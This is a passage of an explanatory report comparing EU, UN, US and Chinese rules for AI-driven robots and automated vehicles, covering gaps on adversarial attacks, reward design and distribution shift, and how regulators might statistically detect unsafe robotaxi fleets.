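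The EU AI Act sets more detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Developers must use representative data, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and where appropriate protect the system against adversarial examples, which the act mentions by name. These requirements do not apply to robots yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also means they will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date.

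EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says this reorganises the obligations rather than removing them, but notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will have to meet the general machinery requirements without the detailed ones for AI.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", so that a component now has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks. A VLA that folds laundry has no such purpose. The definition still includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, but it's unclear whether a policy has malfunctioned if it runs exactly as trained and hits somebody. If it hasn't, the law would cover the guard that limits the arm's movement without covering the model that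 controls the arm.

The AI Act affects cars differently, mainly through vehicle approval law. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and in 2026 it added specifications for automated valet parking to them.

### United Nations, American and Chinese rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving with the same technical requirements. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, one is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and the other is a template that countries can write into national law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

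Neither text was binding on manufacturers everywhere when the forum adopted it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later. But according to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the first text, Regulation 185, counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text binds manufacturers only in countries that have put it into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said the country's national rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

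Under the UN's rules on automated driving, manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests and a recorder for safety data, and must keep monitoring their vehicles in use. The automated system has to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation tool, which gives an assessor a way to question results from an unrealistic simulator. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning and not a final validation of the technology.

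In the United States, manufacturers don't need approval before selling a car. They certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA's main power is to order a recall for a safety defect, although companies usually start recalls themselves. Legally, a defect can lie in how a vehicle performs, so the agency doesn't have to find a broken part or explain what went wrong inside a network. This definition suits learned components well, but the agency generally needs evidence of dangerous behaviour before it can order a recall, and for rare errors that evidence may come only from cars already on the road.

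Much of that evidence comes from crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The agency has asked to continue collecting them for three more years, with fewer reporting requirements. Its other work in the first half of 2026 focused on relief for manufacturers, including a search for outdated standards, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require a safety case. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

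China presented its first national system of standards for humanoids and other robots with AI in early 2026. One of its six parts covers data and the training and deployment of models, and another covers safety and ethics, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In early December, the industry ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. The draft would restrict emotional interaction, protect personal data and give every robot a tamper-proof identification number, the newspaper reports. These rules address how a humanoid treats its user and would do little to prevent it from falling on someone because its learned policy misjudged a step.

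### Which failures do the documents cover?

| Document | Adversarial attacks | Reward design | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Excludes cybersecurity threats | No specific requirement | A central subject |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Robustness in general | General development requirements | Data requirements and monitoring |
| UL 4600 | Security as a topic in the safety case | Only as part of a broader argument | Gaps in data and changes in conditions |
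| ISO 10218 | General cybersecurity | No specific requirement | No specific requirement for learned parts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Foreseeable malicious acts | Limits on tasks and on learning in use | Foreseeable abnormal situations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adversarial examples by name | No specific requirement | Representative data and robustness |
| UN rules on automated driving | Mostly through separate cybersecurity rules | No specific requirement | Varied tests and monitoring in use |
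| US recall law | Only as a safety defect | Only as a safety defect | Only as a safety defect |

Neither safety nor cybersecurity standards for cars clearly cover adversarial attacks on perception. ISO 21448 applies if ordinary graffiti makes a car fail to detect a stop sign, but it leaves the case to cybersecurity engineers if an attacker painted the same pattern on purpose. Their main documents, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155, focus on protecting the vehicle's electronics, software and communications, none of which a printed patch breaks into. A developer can close this gap by having its safety and cybersecurity teams study the same list of misleading signs, regardless of who made them.

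These documents give reward design the least attention. The Machinery Regulation would forbid a robot with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside its defined task, which could include opening the wrong drawer. But none of the documents requires a check of the reward before training, like the one Luo and colleagues used. They also set no minimum resistance to printed patches and no maximum error rate for a learned component in unfamiliar conditions.

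### Should regulators examine the process or the results?

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the United Nations rules explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Supporters of this approach can point out that very low failure rates are impossible to prove before release. Developers may also train for a fixed test, and a car that passes 50 published scenarios can still fail in one outside the test. A good average can hide a specific danger, such as repeatedly driving past stopped school buses.

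Nobody has shown how much a given development process reduces the accident rate of a learned component. Auditors can confirm that a company reviewed its data, but the network may still miss pedestrians. Measured results let outsiders compare companies without trusting each one's account of its own work, but only if the companies report incidents honestly, which Cruise did not.

Fatal crashes are rare, so it can take years to detect a dangerous fleet from deaths alone. Suppose a robotaxi fleet is involved in twice as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Over 830 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 9 deaths at the American rate given earlier. A regulator could suspend the fleet after the 15th death in that distance. This rule would catch the dangerous fleet 79% of the time, and would wrongly suspend a fleet as safe as human drivers about 4% of the time. At two million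 miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025, covering that distance would take eight years, and the dangerous fleet would be involved in about 18 deaths in that time. Injury crashes are much more common. At the earlier example's rate of 4 per million miles, the same test would take only 2.25 million miles.

A regulator could also use operating results to check individual claims in a safety case, which takes far less time than waiting for deaths. If a safety case claims that a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each meet 50 pedestrians a day should miss about 15 a day. If the true rate is three in 10,000, the fleet will miss about 45, and the company could discover the difference within a day or two.

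The company can count these misses only if it notices them, for example by comparing the camera's detections with the LiDAR's, or with later images taken when the pedestrian is closer. It would not count pedestrians whom every sensor misses throughout. The regulator would also need to receive the counts. The United Nations rules require manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, but a missed pedestrian who walks away unharmed may not qualify as one.
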